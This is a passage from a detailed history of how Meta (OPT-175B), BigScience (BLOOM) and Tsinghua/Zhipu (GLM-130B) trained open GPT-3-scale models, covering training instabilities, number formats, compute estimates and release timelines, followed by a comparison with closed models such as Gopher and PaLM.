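The A100 can also use bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which is less precise but has about the same range as 32-bit numbers. Using it would have made the scaling factor largely unnecessary. According to Teague, Zhang called the failure to use it an oversight. OpenAI's older V100s did not support bfloat16.

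The engineers tried several fixes while the run was under way:

Early in run 12, Meta's team lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. A set of gradients with a length of 3 would then shrink to a tenth of its size instead of a third. This made training more stable by limiting the damage a bad batch could do.

Resetting the scaling factor to a higher value after it collapsed let small gradients affect training again. The run recovered from some divergences this way but not others, presumably because the reset didn't address the cause of the overflows.

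**A different optimizer.** The team wondered whether Adam itself was at fault and tried to replace it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler method. SGD moves each weight by the learning rate times the current gradient. Adam instead moves it by

learning rate × m ÷ (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is normally a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The engineers saw a way to imitate SGD without changing the program. They set ε to 100, so large that √v no longer mattered, and multiplied the learning rate by 100 to compensate. They also meant to stop the averaging, so that m would be just the current gradient. After six segments of the run they discovered that this last setting had never taken effect, which made the results worthless. They then tried real SGD, but the model soon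 stopped improving and they returned to Adam. The trial was hardly a fair test of SGD, since the learning rate was probably too low and weight decay wasn't working.

**Lowering the learning rate** was the most dependable remedy. Whenever the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued at a lower rate. After the SGD episode, they reduced the maximum learning rate from 9 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵, the value OpenAI had used. They later lowered it to 4 × 10⁻⁵, raised it back to 6 × 10⁻⁵ and finally lowered it to 3 × 10⁻⁵. A lower rate is safer but can slow learning, so they did not want to reduce it more than necessary.

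Meta also switched to a newer version of Megatron in the middle of the run, which slowed the growth of the last layer's output and sped up training.

These changes overlapped, and the team never repeated the run with one of them left out, so their separate effects are uncertain. Teague noted that Meta's 66-billion-parameter model was even less stable than the 175-billion one, so size alone does not explain the instability.

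### Thirty-four days of computing in 63

The run ended on 6 January 2022 after about 143,000 steps. The team's final update put its training compute at 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP. At the highest reported speed, 992 GPUs would have needed:

(4.30 × 10²³) ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.95 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 34 days

Training lasted from 5 November to 6 January, or 63 days counting both the first and the last. Zhang has also given its length as 56 days. The shorter figure probably leaves out run 11, since counting back 56 days from the end gives 11 November, close to the start of run 12. Even at 56 days, training took 22 days longer than it would have at full speed.

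The total of 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP is also larger than the rule of six would suggest. The rule gives 3.15 × 10²³, the same as for GPT-3. Most of the difference almost certainly comes from the memory-saving technique that EleutherAI seems to have used too, which raises the six operations to eight:

8 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The remaining 0.1 × 10²³ or so comes from attention, the exchange of information between positions in the text, which the rule leaves out. Meta's GPUs therefore did over a third more arithmetic than the rule predicts, but OPT-175B had no more training than GPT-3.

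At their theoretical peak, 992 A100s could have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations over the full 63 days. Only 19% of that capacity was used for the operations counted under the rule of six. Estimating a project's length from a reported speed of 47% of peak can therefore give a figure that is far too low.

Zhang and colleagues did not break down the lost time by cause. Some of it went to run 11 and the SGD trials, and some to finding and replacing faulty machines. The engineers also lost work each time they went back to an earlier checkpoint. The GPUs reached at most 147 teraFLOP/s, so the run may often have been slower even when nothing was wrong.

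Better hardware would have prevented some of these delays, but the engineers also had to work out what had gone wrong each time. A rising loss could come from a bug, a poor setting or a faulty chip. Zhang said at Stanford that the team had no good way to tell these apart besides trial and error. Many of the faults were also hard to reproduce on a small scale, which limited how much practice on smaller models could help. OpenAI must have dealt with similar problems in 2020, but its paper had almost nothing about them that Meta could use.

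Judging by carbon emissions, the final run was only about half of the whole effort. Zhang and colleagues estimated that it emitted 75 tons, about a seventh of an outside estimate for GPT-3, and thought that including trial runs, smaller models and downtime would roughly double that figure.

### The release in May 2022

Meta released OPT-175B on 3 May 2022, almost four months after it finished training. In that time the researchers tested the model on 16 standard language tasks, on dialogue, and for bias and toxicity.

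Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for the 175-billion-parameter weights. Anyone could download the smaller models, which at first went up to 30 billion parameters. Meta added a 66-billion-parameter model in about 23 June, when Weights & Biases published *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available*.

Meta also published its training code, metaseq, and the 114-page logbook. According to Teague, this was apparently the first time the developers of a large language model had released their log of experiments. Other teams could now read about failures that papers usually left out, but they could not use the log as step-by-step instructions. The engineers had settled most questions by arguing among themselves, and Teague thought reproducing such a run exactly was still a distant goal.

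The project's main dates were:

| Stage | Date | Full months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts at full size | about October 2021 | 16 |
| Start of run 11 | 5 November 2021 | 17 |
| Start of run 12 | mid-November 2021 | 17 |
| End of training | 6 January 2022 | 19 |
| Release of OPT-175B | 3 May 2022 | 23 |
| Release of OPT-66B | about 23 June 2022 | 24 |

Meta's 23-month lag consisted of 16 months before the team's first attempt, about three months to produce a trained model, and another four to release it. Without any failures or divergences, Meta might have finished training about a month earlier, which would have made little difference to the total.

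## BigScience: BLOOM

BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released it on 12 July 2022, ten weeks after Meta had begun giving OPT-175B to approved researchers. The French state provided the computing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, provided paid staff, and hundreds of volunteers joined them. BigScience wanted a model of similar size to GPT-3 that worked in dozens of languages, rather than a copy of GPT-3.

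### The Jean Zay grant

Jean Zay is a public supercomputer south of Paris. GENCI, the agency that equips France's national computing centres, owns it, and IDRIS, a centre of the national research organisation CNRS, runs it. In late 2020 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, began talking to both bodies about what AI researchers could do with its nearly 2,700 GPUs. They soon settled on a language model with around 100 billion parameters, as Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues recounted in *BigScience* (2022). They objected that companies were training such models in private, without oversight from other researchers. BigScience started in January 2021 as an application for computing time, and the organizers held a launch event in May.

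Hugging Face estimated that the grant was worth €3 million. That is plausible, since the 1.08 million GPU-hours of the final run would have cost about $3.2 million at the $2.93 an hour that Google charged for an A100. BigScience gave the equivalent of $2–5 million in cloud computing, while Elizabeth Gibney gave a figure of $7 million in a *Nature* article, which McCarty (2022) shared with a mailing list in the post *BLOOM*. French press releases also mention 5 million hours of computing, presumably the CPU-hours that BigDATAwire (2022) reported rather than GPU-hours.

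Jean Zay did not yet have the machines used to train BLOOM when the project began. Its operators unveiled an extension on 17 November 2021, HPCwire reported. The research ministry paid for the extension, which consisted of 52 servers with eight A100s each, according to Data Center Dynamics. BigScience had exclusive use of 52 such servers for 18 weeks, apparently the whole extension.

### Volunteers and paid staff

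More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to 365 of them. Participants came from 38 countries and organized themselves into 30 working groups, on subjects ranging from engineering and data to evaluation and law. The groups tried to decide by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone affected before moving on. Live meetings were best for subtle questions but hard to arrange for people on every continent.

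A much smaller group than BigScience could have trained a multilingual model. Akiki and colleagues thought that some of the modelling groups and the engineers would have been enough, along with someone to filter an existing collection of web text. But BigScience also wanted people outside the big American laboratories, including speakers of the model's languages, to have a say in how it was built.

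BigScience never became a legal entity, because setting one up would have taken too long. It therefore could not pay contributors or buy licences for text. When a deadline approached and the volunteers were not ready, Hugging Face often assigned its own employees to the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubted that the project would have achieved what it did without these employees. More than half a dozen Hugging Face employees worked full-time on the training, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, and engineers at Microsoft spent many weeks adapting their software to the project's needs.

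### The ROOTS corpus

The volunteers' main product besides the model was ROOTS, a collection of 498 datasets with 1.61 terabytes of text. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) documents how they built it. Its co-authors include Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who had replicated GPT-2, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI.

| Language | Gigabytes | Share |
|---|---|---|
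| English | 485 | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 | 16% |
| French | 208 | 13% |
| Spanish | 175 | 11% |
| 13 programming languages | 175 | 11% |
| Portuguese | 79 | 5% |
| Arabic | 75 | 5% |
| All others | 156 | 10% |

BigScience began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any three people fluent in another language could then add it if they chose the sources and guided the processing. This gave ROOTS 46 natural languages, but some have very little text. The Niger-Congo languages of Africa together make up 0.4 gigabytes, or 0.02% of the total.

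Participants found 252 sources at hackathons and through their own research, and asked some owners, such as the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission. Fluent speakers set the thresholds for filtering out spam and other text not written for human readers. The 252 sources were not enough for a model of BLOOM's size, so BigScience took 38% of the corpus from OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl.

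In August 2021, BigScience was working on a 13-billion-parameter test model (Stanford CRFM, 2021). The engineers trained it on English web text from OSCAR, and it did worse on English tests than OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the team had reason not to rely on web pages alone.

BigScience made 223 of the 498 datasets freely available and invited researchers to apply for access to the rest. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues explained in *BLOOM* (2022) that licences, privacy risks and agreements with the owners prevented a full release.

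### From a compute budget to a model

BigScience knew how much computing time it would get and had to choose a model that would use it well. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, set aside four of the 52 servers as spares, which left 384 GPUs for 18 weeks. They assumed that each would perform 100 trillion useful operations per second, not counting the repeated ones that save memory:

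18 × 7 × 24 hours × 384 GPUs = 1,161,216 GPU-hours

1,161,216 × 3,600 × (100 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

They lowered the total to 3.89 × 10²³ to allow for interruptions. Their scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the results of smaller runs, recommended 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens. But the rarer languages would then have had too little text, so the team decided on 300 to 400 billion tokens. The rule of six gives the corresponding sizes:

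(3.89 × 10²³) ÷ (6 × 400 × 10⁹) ≈ 162 billion parameters

(3.89 × 10²³) ÷ (6 × 300 × 10⁹) ≈ 216 billion parameters

The engineers then measured the speed of 20 designs. They chose one with 176 billion parameters in 70 wide layers, which ran 3% faster than a similar model with 82 narrower layers. The model was thus close to GPT-3 in size partly because of the budget, although the grant application had also proposed a model of similar size.

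In 2022, while BLOOM was training, researchers published a new scaling law that favoured smaller models and more text. Under that law, the best model for the same compute would have had about 50 billion parameters and been trained on a trillion tokens. BigScience did not have enough text for this, since ROOTS contained only about 341 billion tokens, but it did extend the training by 25 billion tokens of repeated text.

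BigScience also tested whether GPT-3's basic design was a good one. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) compares several kinds of transformer, which the team trained on Google's TPUs. GPT-3's kind, which only predicts the next token, did best on new tasks straight after training.

For smaller changes the team used models with 1.3 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over 27 English tasks, where guessing would score 33.3%. The training texts differed between experiments, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

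| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| ALiBi instead of learned positions | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| Extra normalization after the embedding | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| 13 languages instead of English only | 41.7% | 38.6% |

ALiBi is a way of telling the model how far apart two tokens are. Attention gives every earlier token a score, and tokens with higher scores have more influence on the prediction. GPT-3 learned a separate set of numbers for each position in its input. ALiBi instead lowers the score of distant tokens:

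adjusted score = score − m × distance

Each layer runs many copies of attention in parallel, and each copy has its own fixed value of m. Copies with a large m concentrate on nearby words, while those with a small m can also use words much further back.

Training in 13 languages reduced the small model's advantage over guessing on English tasks by more than a third. The reduction may have been smaller for BLOOM, because larger models handled many languages better in the team's other experiments.

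### The failed 104-billion-parameter model

Before the A100s arrived, BigScience tried to train a model with 104 billion parameters on Jean Zay's older V100s. Training was under way by late September 2021, according to the dates in BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021). The engineers used FP16, the number format that later caused Meta so much trouble, and the loss kept diverging. Changes to Adam's settings, weight decay and gradient clipping did not help. The engineers gave up after several months, and Hugging Face called the attempt "a complete failure".

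The engineers blamed FP16 and used bfloat16 for BLOOM. The two formats divide their 16 bits differently:

| Format | Sign | Exponent (range) | Fraction (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 bit | 5 bits | 10 bits |
| bfloat16 | 1 bit | 8 bits | 7 bits |

The extra exponent bits let bfloat16 represent numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸, but it is so coarse that it cannot represent 257, and 256 + 1 rounds to 256. When a program adds up gradients from many small pieces of a batch, the smaller contributions can disappear. To prevent this, Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft wrote an optimizer in January 2022 that did these additions in 32 bits. It also kept a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates were not lost. BigScience had to wait for the A100s before it could use bfloat16.

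The engineers also kept a remedy they had found during the failed run, which was to normalize each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, before it entered the first layer. This had made the 104-billion-parameter model much more stable, but it lowered the small models' scores by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12% of their advantage over guessing. BigScience accepted the lower scores to avoid another failure. The team had to decide before the run because the normalization step has its own weights, which the model learns along with the rest. Le Scao and colleagues later acknowledged in the BLOOM paper that bfloat16 might have made the step unnecessary.

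### The run from March to July 2022

BigScience started training BLOOM on 11 March 2022 and finished on 6 July, after 117 days. The engineers combined Nvidia's Megatron-LM with Microsoft's DeepSpeed, as EleutherAI had done. Megatron-LM provided the transformer and tensor parallelism, while DeepSpeed provided pipeline parallelism and divided Adam's running averages among the copies of the model.

BLOOM's many languages led to a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, which made the model harder to divide evenly among GPUs. Its embedding table takes up 7.2 gigabytes, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary layer. If the engineers had simply added the table to the first and last pipeline stages, those GPUs would have needed far more memory than the others, so they counted it as a layer at each end and divided 72 layers among the GPUs instead of 70.

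In the fastest configuration each GPU reached 156 teraFLOP/s, half of its theoretical peak. BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, and the rule of six gives its training compute:

6 × (176.2 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.87 × 10²³ FLOP

BLOOM's training compute was 23% more than GPT-3's and within 1% of what the team had planned. Le Scao and colleagues reported 1,082,990 GPU-hours, so the GPUs averaged 99 teraFLOP/s over the whole run, counting only operations included in the rule of six. The plan had assumed 100. The average was 32% of the GPUs' theoretical capacity, compared with 19% for Meta.

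BigScience lost much less time than Meta did. BLOOM's training run had about 87,000 steps, and each step took 105 seconds in the engineers' tests. At that speed and without interruptions, training would have taken 106 days instead of 117. Meta needed 63 days for about 34 days of computing.

More reliable hardware was part of the reason. BigScience had one or two GPU failures a week, while Meta, which used two and a half times as many GPUs, replaced about 11 machines a week. BigScience's engineers saved a checkpoint every three hours and had spare servers ready, so they typically lost an hour and a half per failure. A software fault and full disks caused several stoppages of five to ten hours. Most of the time, one person was enough to monitor the run.

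BLOOM's training loss spiked only once, and the model soon recovered. Hugging Face attributed this largely to bfloat16. The evidence supports that explanation, but other choices may also have helped. BLOOM had the extra normalization and ALiBi, which had made training smoother in the small models, and BigScience used OpenAI's learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ from the start, whereas Meta began with a higher one.

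The final run produced only 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing. The rest came from other work such as trial runs and evaluation.

### What set the timetable

BLOOM came out 25 months after GPT-3. BigScience began about seven months after GPT-3's release, spent another 14 months preparing, and trained the model for almost four. It released BLOOM six days after training ended, whereas Meta had taken almost four months to release its model after training.

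The size of the collaboration probably slowed it down at first. The organizers spent January to May 2021 recruiting people and setting up working groups. Meta's team, by contrast, made its first attempt at the full model about a month after the team formed.

From the autumn of 2021, hardware mattered more. To start the final run before the A100s arrived, BigScience needed to get a large model to train on V100s. OpenAI had done this with GPT-3, but BigScience's engineers had tried for months and failed. They did not get the A100s until the last moment, and then had to debug the new optimizer. Some faults appeared only when they used all 48 servers at once. Hugging Face described these two months as the hardest part of the project. In GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022), chief executive Philippe Lavocat called the extension of Jean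 Zay decisive.

The allocation also set a deadline for the volunteers. Akiki and colleagues wrote that the groups had to do much of the data work in parallel, even though some steps should have come after others. BigScience had also wanted to found an international organization to govern the data, but ran out of time. A smaller team might have prepared its text months earlier and then waited for the same GPUs, so the slow start probably added little to the total time.

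### A different model of the same scale

BLOOM easily meets Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-like model, but it differs from GPT-3 in many ways:

| | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Layers | 96 | 70 |
| Numbers per token in each layer | 12,288 | 14,336 |
| Positions | learned | ALiBi |
| Batch size | 3.2 million tokens | 4.2 million tokens |
| Length of training | 300 billion tokens | 366 billion tokens |
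| Training text | mostly English | 46 natural and 13 programming languages |

BLOOM's most important difference from GPT-3 is its training text. If English had the same share of the tokens as of the bytes, BLOOM was trained on about 110 billion English tokens, far fewer than GPT-3. Users who wanted GPT-3's abilities in English were therefore getting a model trained mostly on text other than English. For French, Spanish or Arabic, BLOOM was the first model with more than 100 billion parameters.

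Anyone who accepts BLOOM's licence, including companies, can download and use the weights for free. The licence's 13 restrictions are intended to prevent harmful uses and also cover models made by fine-tuning or distilling BLOOM. EleutherAI had imposed no such restrictions on GPT-NeoX-20B, while Meta's terms for OPT-175B were much stricter than BLOOM's.

BigScience released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence and published its training logs and intermediate checkpoints, so researchers could study how the model changed as it learned. Running BLOOM was harder, since Hugging Face assumed that a user would need eight A100 GPUs. It offered an API for users without that hardware.

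## Tsinghua University and Zhipu: GLM-130B

The Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) at Tsinghua University planned GLM-130B in December 2021, before it had the GPUs to train the model. Zhipu.AI, a Chinese start-up, supplied the GPUs the following spring. The group wanted an open model at least as good as GPT-3 that also knew Chinese and could run on a single server. It announced the finished model on 4 August 2022, 26 months after GPT-3.

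### Five months without enough GPUs

Tsinghua KEG says the idea for GLM-130B came up at a brainstorming meeting. The group objected that most people could not use GPT-3 and that it supported only English. The group had already built WuDao, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, but WuDao was divided into 480 "experts" and used only some of them for each token. Training a model like GPT-3, which uses all its parameters for every token, was a different task.

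At first, no organization would fund such a large project and let the group release the result for free. In January 2022, a sponsor lent the group some GPUs for tests, and the group first tried to train a model with around 100 billion parameters. Machines failed at random, the program used far more memory than expected, and training was slower than the group had calculated. PACMAN, a Tsinghua team that works on parallel computing, helped fix most of the bugs.

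In March the group was still short of computing time and took whatever test runs it could get. It adapted its code to Nvidia's GPUs and to three Chinese processors (Huawei's Ascend 910, the Hygon DCU and Sunway). On one system, each processor had so little memory that the group had to split the model into a pipeline with very many stages. Keeping every stage busy required batches of up to 12,000 passages, which were so large that the model learned badly.

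Some failures were unrelated to the model's design. In April, a trial run diverged after a week, and the group then found that the stages of the pipeline were reading the training text in different orders. The first stage takes in a passage and the last compares the model's predictions with the correct tokens, so the predictions were being compared with tokens from the wrong passages.

Zhipu offered its GPUs on 26 April. Three of the student developers, including the paper's two lead authors, had interned there. After another week of tests, the group started the final run.

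| Stage | Date | Full months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | December 2021 | 18 |
| First attempt at full scale | January 2022 | 19 |
| Zhipu's offer | 26 April 2022 | 22 |
| Start of the final run | 6 May 2022 | 23 |
| End of training | 3 July 2022 | 25 |
| Announcement | 4 August 2022 | 26 |
| 4-bit version | 24 August 2022 | 26 |
| Paper | 6 October 2022 | 28 |

The project took eight months from first plan to announcement, about as long as Meta's OPT-175B project. GLM-130B came out later because the group started later.

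### The final run

The cluster had 96 servers with eight A100s each, or 768 GPUs, and the group could use it for 60 days. It trained the model on 400 billion tokens, half of them English and half Chinese. The rule of six gives the training compute:

6 × (130 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.12 × 10²³ FLOP

This is within 1% of GPT-3's total. GLM-130B had about a quarter fewer parameters and trained on a third more text.

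The group split each copy of the model among 32 GPUs, using four-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages, so the cluster held 24 copies. A full batch had 4,224 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 8.7 million tokens, nearly three times as many as GPT-3's. Each copy received 176 of the passages and passed them through the pipeline one after another. The share of time that a stage spent idle was therefore:

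(8 − 1) ÷ (176 + 8 − 1) ≈ 3.8%

EleutherAI's shorter pipeline had been idle for about 8.6% of the time, because it split its batches into far fewer pieces.

Tsinghua KEG reported that the GPUs reached 43.3% of their theoretical peak, or 32.5% without the repeated operations that save memory. The ratio between these figures is the expected eight to six. At the reported speed, an uninterrupted run would have taken:

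(3.12 × 10²³) ÷ (768 × 0.325 × 312 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.0 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 46 days

The actual run took 59 days. Hardware failures stopped it many times and probably account for most of the difference. The GPUs averaged about 26% of their theoretical capacity on useful operations over the whole run, compared with 32% for BLOOM and 19% for OPT-175B. The group published a log that details every restart, and OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing platform, hosts a copy.

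Tsinghua KEG estimated in an early description of the project that the run would cost $4.9 million at public cloud prices. The run's 1.09 million GPU-hours would have cost $3.2 million, the same as BLOOM's final run, at Google's price of $2.93 an hour for an A100. The group stopped training because its time on the cluster had run out, although the model's test scores were still rising. It estimated that a model of this size should ideally train on about 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it had used, and looked for a sponsor to continue.

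### A model that fills in blanks

GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM predict each token from the tokens before it. The Tsinghua group used its own design, the General Language Model (GLM), which learns by filling in blanks. One or more stretches of text are removed, and the model reconstructs them token by token, using the words on both sides of each blank. For example, given "The cat ___ and fell asleep", it might have to produce "sat on the mat".

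In 30% of the training passages, the blanks averaged three tokens and together made up 15% of the text. In the other 70%, the program removed everything after a random point, and the model had to continue the passage as GPT-3 would. Unlike GPT-3, it processed each token in the opening using the later tokens there as well as the earlier ones.

The English text came from EleutherAI's Pile, which Meta had also used. For Chinese, the group combined an existing collection, WuDaoCorpora, with online forums, encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites.

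The group also devoted 5% of the training tokens to tasks written as instructions with answers, taken from 74 datasets. This was another departure from GPT-3, which had no such training. For about the first 23,000 steps, roughly half the run, the program mistakenly used some datasets that the group had meant to leave out and omitted others that it had meant to include. After the correction, the model still seemed to retain the earlier examples, so the group warned users not to test it on the datasets included by mistake.

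### More than 30 failed trials

Before the final run, more than 30 trials at around 100 billion parameters failed. The group kept the FP16 number format, although it caused much of the trouble. BigScience's solution, bfloat16, would have taken about 15% more memory and did not work on V100s or several other chips the group wanted to support.

One source of overflow was attention. To decide how much one token should influence another, the model multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. GLM-130B's lists have 128 numbers each. If every number were 23, the sum would be:

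128 × 23 × 23 = 67,712

This is above FP16's limit of 65,504, although 23 is not a large number. In real lists, positive and negative values partly cancel out, but the group found that the scores grew as models became larger. It therefore switched to 32-bit numbers for the softmax, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The switch hardly slowed training, and the rest of the model's calculations could stay in 16 bits.

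Large numbers also built up from layer to layer. Both parts of a layer, attention and the feed-forward network, add their results to the numbers they receive. GPT-3 and most later models normalize only the copy of those numbers that enters the part:

x + Part(Norm(x))

The running total, x, is never rescaled on its way through the layers and can become extremely large. The original transformer of 2017 instead normalized the total after every addition, which kept it within bounds but made large models hard to train. The group tried both arrangements, and a third with extra normalization, but none of them was stable enough. It then adopted DeepNorm, a method that other researchers had just published:

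Norm(√(2N) × x + Part(x))

Here N is the number of layers. GLM-130B has 70, so the program multiplies x by √140, or about 11.8, before adding the new result. It also starts some of the weights in each part at about a twelfth of their usual size. Each part therefore makes only a small change at the start of training. The normalization still keeps the total within bounds.

The paper attributes much of the run's stability to DeepNorm. But according to the group's own timeline, trials with DeepNorm kept diverging until the group also switched the softmax to 32-bit precision, so it probably needed both changes.

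### Shrinking the embedding gradient

The group noticed that a collapse usually came a few steps after a spike in gradient size, and the spike usually began in the embedding layer. Early in training, this layer's gradients were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers.

The group fixed this with one line of code:

embedding = α × embedding + (1 − α) × detach(embedding)

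"Detach" makes the program treat a value as a constant when it calculates gradients. The two terms add up to the original embedding, so the model's predictions do not change. But the gradient passes only through the first term, which multiplies it by α. The group set α to 0.1, which cut the gradient to a tenth of its size. In a trial without this change, training diverged at around 5,000 steps.

The reason this works is less obvious. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size, so a constant factor of 0.1 mostly cancels out in the updates to the embeddings themselves. The benefit may come from gradient clipping, which scales down all the gradients together. Without the factor, a spike in the embedding layer's gradient would shrink the updates to every other layer. Smaller gradients are also less likely to overflow.

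In the group's trials, BigScience's embedding normalization stabilized training about as well as shrinking the embedding gradient, but the group avoided it because it lowered test scores. The loss diverged only three times during the final run, all late, and shrinking the embedding gradient further helped each time. Lowering the learning rate, Meta's main remedy, worked only sometimes.

### From one server to four gaming cards

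The group chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 260 of the server's 320 gigabytes of GPU memory. A model with 175 billion parameters would need 350. The group kept GPT-3's width of 12,288 numbers per token and reduced the number of layers from 96 to 70.

On 24 August, less than three weeks after the announcement, the group released a version that stored most weights in four bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. For each row or column in a table of weights, the program finds the largest weight, ignoring its sign, and divides it by 7 to get a step size, s. It then stores every weight w as a whole number from −7 to 7:

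stored number = round(w ÷ s)

If the largest weight is 0.35, the step size is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 is 2.4 steps, which the program stores as 2 and later reads back as 0.10. If the same row also had one weight of 3.5, the step size would be 0.5 and the 0.12 would become zero. The method therefore works well only if few weights are much larger than the rest.

GLM-130B's weights happened to suit 4-bit compression. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, compression lowered its accuracy only from 80.2% to 79.5%. BLOOM's accuracy fell from 64% to 48% even with the best 4-bit method the group tried, because some of its layers had more uneven weights.

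| Version | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could run it |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 260 GB | 8 A100s with 40 GB each |
| 8-bit | about 140 GB | 8 RTX 3090s with 24 GB each |
| 4-bit | about 70 GB | 4 RTX 3090s with 24 GB each, or 8 RTX 2080 Tis with 11 GB each |

The RTX cards are consumer products, sold mainly for games. Four RTX 3090s needed about eight seconds to write 128 tokens, roughly twice as long as eight A100s. According to OpenI's *Quantization of GLM-130B*, the machine also needed more than 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory, because the program loaded the 16-bit weights before compressing them. A university department could still afford such a machine far more easily than a server full of A100s.

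### Who could get the weights

The August announcement called the weights "publicly available", and the group said it wanted anyone, anywhere to be able to download them. But when Cottier checked on 13 October 2022, users had to apply for the weights through a form much like Meta's. The paper, published a week earlier, also describes the weights as open to anyone, yet an appendix mentions "granting model weight to applicants" who promise not to use the model for harm. The weights had a separate licence from the code, which was under Apache 2.0.

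GLM-130B therefore had gated access by October 2022, and perhaps from the start. It is unclear how many applicants the group turned down, if any. The group had itself applied several times for OPT-175B through Meta's form, waited for months and still had no access when it wrote the paper, so it had to compare GLM-130B with scores that others had published. In April 2023 a Hugging Face user posted 4-bit weights prepared for four GPUs, apparently without requiring an application (ianZzzzzz, 2023, *GLM-130B-quant-int4-4gpu*).

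By August 2022, people could already download other models of this scale without applying for access. In June, 24 months after GPT-3, the Russian internet company Yandex had released YaLM-100B, a Russian and English model with 100 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It was smaller than GPT-3 but was available as a free download a few weeks before BLOOM.

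## Closed developers that reached GPT-3's scale earlier

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished training Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, in December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Meta finished OPT-175B a year later. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until December 2021. By April 2022, six other developers had announced models of about GPT-3's scale or larger, and none of them had made the weights widely available.

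The compute figures below use the rule of six, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Announced | Full months after GPT-3 | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | December 2021 (trained by December 2020) | 18 (trained after 6–7) | None |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | uncertain, perhaps 3.7 × 10²³ | May 2021 | about 12 | No open weights |
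| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | August 2021 | 14 | API |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | October 2021 | 16 | No open weights |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ | October 2021 | 16 | No open weights |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 billion | unclear, probably similar to GPT-3's | December 2021 | 18 | No open weights |
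| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | April 2022 | 22 | No open weights |

### How firm the compute figures are

HyperCLOVA's training compute is the least certain of the figures. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced the 204-billion-parameter model in a press release but published details only of smaller versions. One public database gives 5.4 × 10²² FLOP without a source, which would mean Naver trained the model on only about 44 billion tokens. If Naver had used its whole collection of 560 billion tokens, the total would be 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that Naver trained an 82-billion-parameter version on 300 billion tokens from that collection, and the table's figure assumes the same number for the largest model. The 82-billion-parameter version alone took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough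 to pass Cottier's threshold of 10²³ for a GPT-3-like model.

Yuan 1.0, a Chinese model, seems at first to have used more compute than GPT-3. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, gave 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days for their model and 3,640 for GPT-3. (One such unit is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.) But their figure for Yuan includes the repeated operations that save memory, and the one for GPT-3 does not. On the same basis as GPT-3, Yuan's total is:

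6 × (245.7 × 10⁹) × (180 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.65 × 10²³ FLOP

This is 16% less than GPT-3's compute, not 12% more.

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, was vague about how much compute ERNIE 3.0 Titan took. Its researchers reported in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) that the model scored higher than Yuan 1.0 on all nine tasks in a set of Chinese tests. However, they used the scores Wu and colleagues had reported for versions of Yuan with 13 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence of which full-size model was better.

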